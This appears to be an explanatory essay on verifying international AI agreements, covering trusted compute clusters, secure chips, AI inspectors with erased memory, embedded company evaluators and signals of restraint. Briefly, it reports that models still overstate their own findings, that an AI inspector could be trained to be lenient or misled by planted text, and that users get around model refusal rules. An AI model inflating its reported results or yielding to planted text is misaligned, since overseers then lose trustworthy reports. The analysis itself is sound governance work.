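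Re-running requires the full data, code and weights, which the inspectors must not be able to take away. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that both sides help secure. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they know that the tests are genuine. The developer controls the building, blocks radio signals and checks everyone and everything that leaves, so the whole room acts as an information barrier. This seems possible, but someone would have to build such a cluster and have skilled attackers test it before two rival governments relied on it.

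### Secure chips and forgetful inspectors

Verifying the work on the AI chips themselves would be more convenient. Some chips already have a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or altering it. The parties agree on the program in advance, and each contributes encrypted data. The hardware runs the program and signs the result, which can be as short as "limit not exceeded". The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this technique with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially.

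In principle, this technique leaks almost nothing, but it depends on hardware that people keep breaking into. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024 alone, and Baker and colleagues cite cases in which individuals on small budgets defeated the protections of leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technique still needs research before regulators or treaty bodies could use it on AI chips, because current versions do not support work spread across several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

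A different weakness of fixed tests is that their designers must foresee every trick. A human inspector can investigate something odd but will remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues therefore consider an AI inspector. It could read the developer's code and data inside a trusted cluster, invent new tests as it went, and give a verdict. The operators would then erase its memory.

Erasing the memory protects weights better than it protects ideas. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters fill about 2 terabytes, so nobody could smuggle them out in a one-page report. But a page is enough to describe a new training method. To be safe, the developer would have to restrict the AI inspector's report to something close to yes or no, and the inspectors' government would then have to accept a verdict without the reasons.

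It would also have to trust the AI. Each side might suspect the other of training the AI to be lenient, or of planting text in the records to mislead it. Epoch AI's research test showed that models still overstate their own findings. Baker and colleagues say that AI inspection may become feasible but that it is unclear when. Progress in AI research would presumably produce better AI inspectors, but it would also leave them less time to inspect.

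### Evaluators inside the companies

While these tools are under development, some companies have given outside evaluators access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

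These arrangements can provide evidence that no meter could, such as how much researchers rely on AI and which experiments managers choose. An evaluator who attends meetings might also notice officials giving orders. But redactions limit what outsiders see, as they did in METR's October assessment.

Copying this arrangement directly between rival states seems unlikely to work. Six Chinese officials with employee-like access to Anthropic would learn its algorithms through their work and could not unlearn them. A suspicious government may also assume that a redacted paragraph hides a violation, whereas a member of the public will probably assume it protects a trade secret. And bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

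Weaker versions are more plausible. Baker and colleagues mention a national verification office that employs citizens of third countries to conduct interviews limited to a narrow list of questions. Nuclear inspectors already accept constant escorts from the host country. A rival could also read METR's published reports and decide how much to trust them. That would reveal no secrets, but it helps the United States very little unless Chinese companies admit evaluators whom Americans consider independent.

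Employees may be the best available witnesses for now. OpenAI credited 287 people in its report on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, so a large secret project would have many potential whistleblowers. Protecting and rewarding them needs no new hardware. A careful government could still confine the secret to a small, loyal group, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work.

### What a promise of restraint would cost

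A government could also try to reassure its rivals about what it would do with powerful AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. A promise that binds a country today may not bind it once it is far stronger than everyone else, and the country's leaders or their aims may change.

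A government can credibly signal peaceful intent only if the penalty for breaking its word would exceed whatever it would gain by doing so. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill isn't enough. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful government and 50 to one that secretly plans to dominate. The peaceful government will spend up to 10 on the gesture, but the other will spend the same, so a rival can't use it to tell them apart.

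| Signal | How it might reassure a rival | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular talks | Breaking a pledge would damage the country's reputation | Cheap to make, and a dominant state might not care about its reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty in the rules that developers write for their models | Models would refuse to help attack other states | Users can often get around such rules, and a rival can't easily check them |
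| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | A president could not easily act alone | Less speed and freedom for the president, and Congress might agree to the attack |
| Closer oversight of secret weapons programmes | More legislators would know about weapons that AI helped to design | Might suggest that such weapons are coming soon |
| American chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise | A large deposit at risk, yet perhaps small beside the gains from dominance |
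| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | They could not strike first | Engineers would have to define an attack precisely enough for a machine to recognise it |

Keeping chips abroad is the most interesting of these, because the United States could still use them remotely while the deposit remained in place. A site like Abilene, which cost around $31 billion, would be a large deposit by present standards. Putting it abroad would also bring American models within reach of the host's spies.

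Patell and Guest expect any single measure to be inadequate but think that several together might be enough if the rival is only moderately worried. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today. Even a convincing set of measures would address how a government uses powerful AI, not whether it is directing a project to build superintelligence. A government could sincerely promise restraint in using AI while directing such a project.

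### Which signs could inspectors verify?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace them. This could make an early agreement possible, but it would reveal more secrets than a later one. The table sorts the signs by what seems possible in late 2026 if the inspected state consents.

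| Sign | Best available check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Satellites and power records | Today, even without consent |
| Chips at declared sites | Visits, serial numbers and cameras | Today |
| One organisation taking over most computing | Audits of ownership and rental contracts | Today, if the contracts are complete |
| Hidden stocks of chips | Factory records, custody checks and spying | Partly today; weak for older chips |
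| Secret training at a declared site | Power meters | After development, with large synchronised runs first |
| Size of a training run | Hashed records and re-running | After development |
| Share of computing used for research | Logs that inspectors check in a trusted cluster | After development, and only with agreed definitions |
| AI doing the research | Embedded evaluators, later perhaps AI inspectors | Partly today, at companies that allow it |
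| Ability of an unreleased model | Tests in a trusted cluster or on secure chips | Small pilots today; more after development |
| State direction | Laws, contracts, interviews and whistleblowers | Today for public arrangements; unreliable for secret orders |
| The aim of building superintelligence | Statements, plans and interviews | No reliable check |

The most advanced tools therefore deal with computing, which private companies and state projects have in common. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for rules about models, data and code, and say that the methods do not necessarily cover who owns or controls a company. To help determine whether a government is behind a violation, they suggest that a treaty could require governments to report violations on their own territory, since governments should normally find out before foreign inspectors do. A prompt report would suggest that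 a company had acted alone, while a failure to report would suggest that the government was involved. This inference assumes that the government knew about the violation, but one with little oversight of its AI industry might not.

Better technology is unlikely to do the same for intent. Inspectors with every line of code could establish what a model can do and what its developer trained it for, but not whether officials want the next model to be a better programmer or the first step to superintelligence. Interviews might reveal what leaders have told their staff, but the leaders may not have decided yet, and their successors could decide differently.
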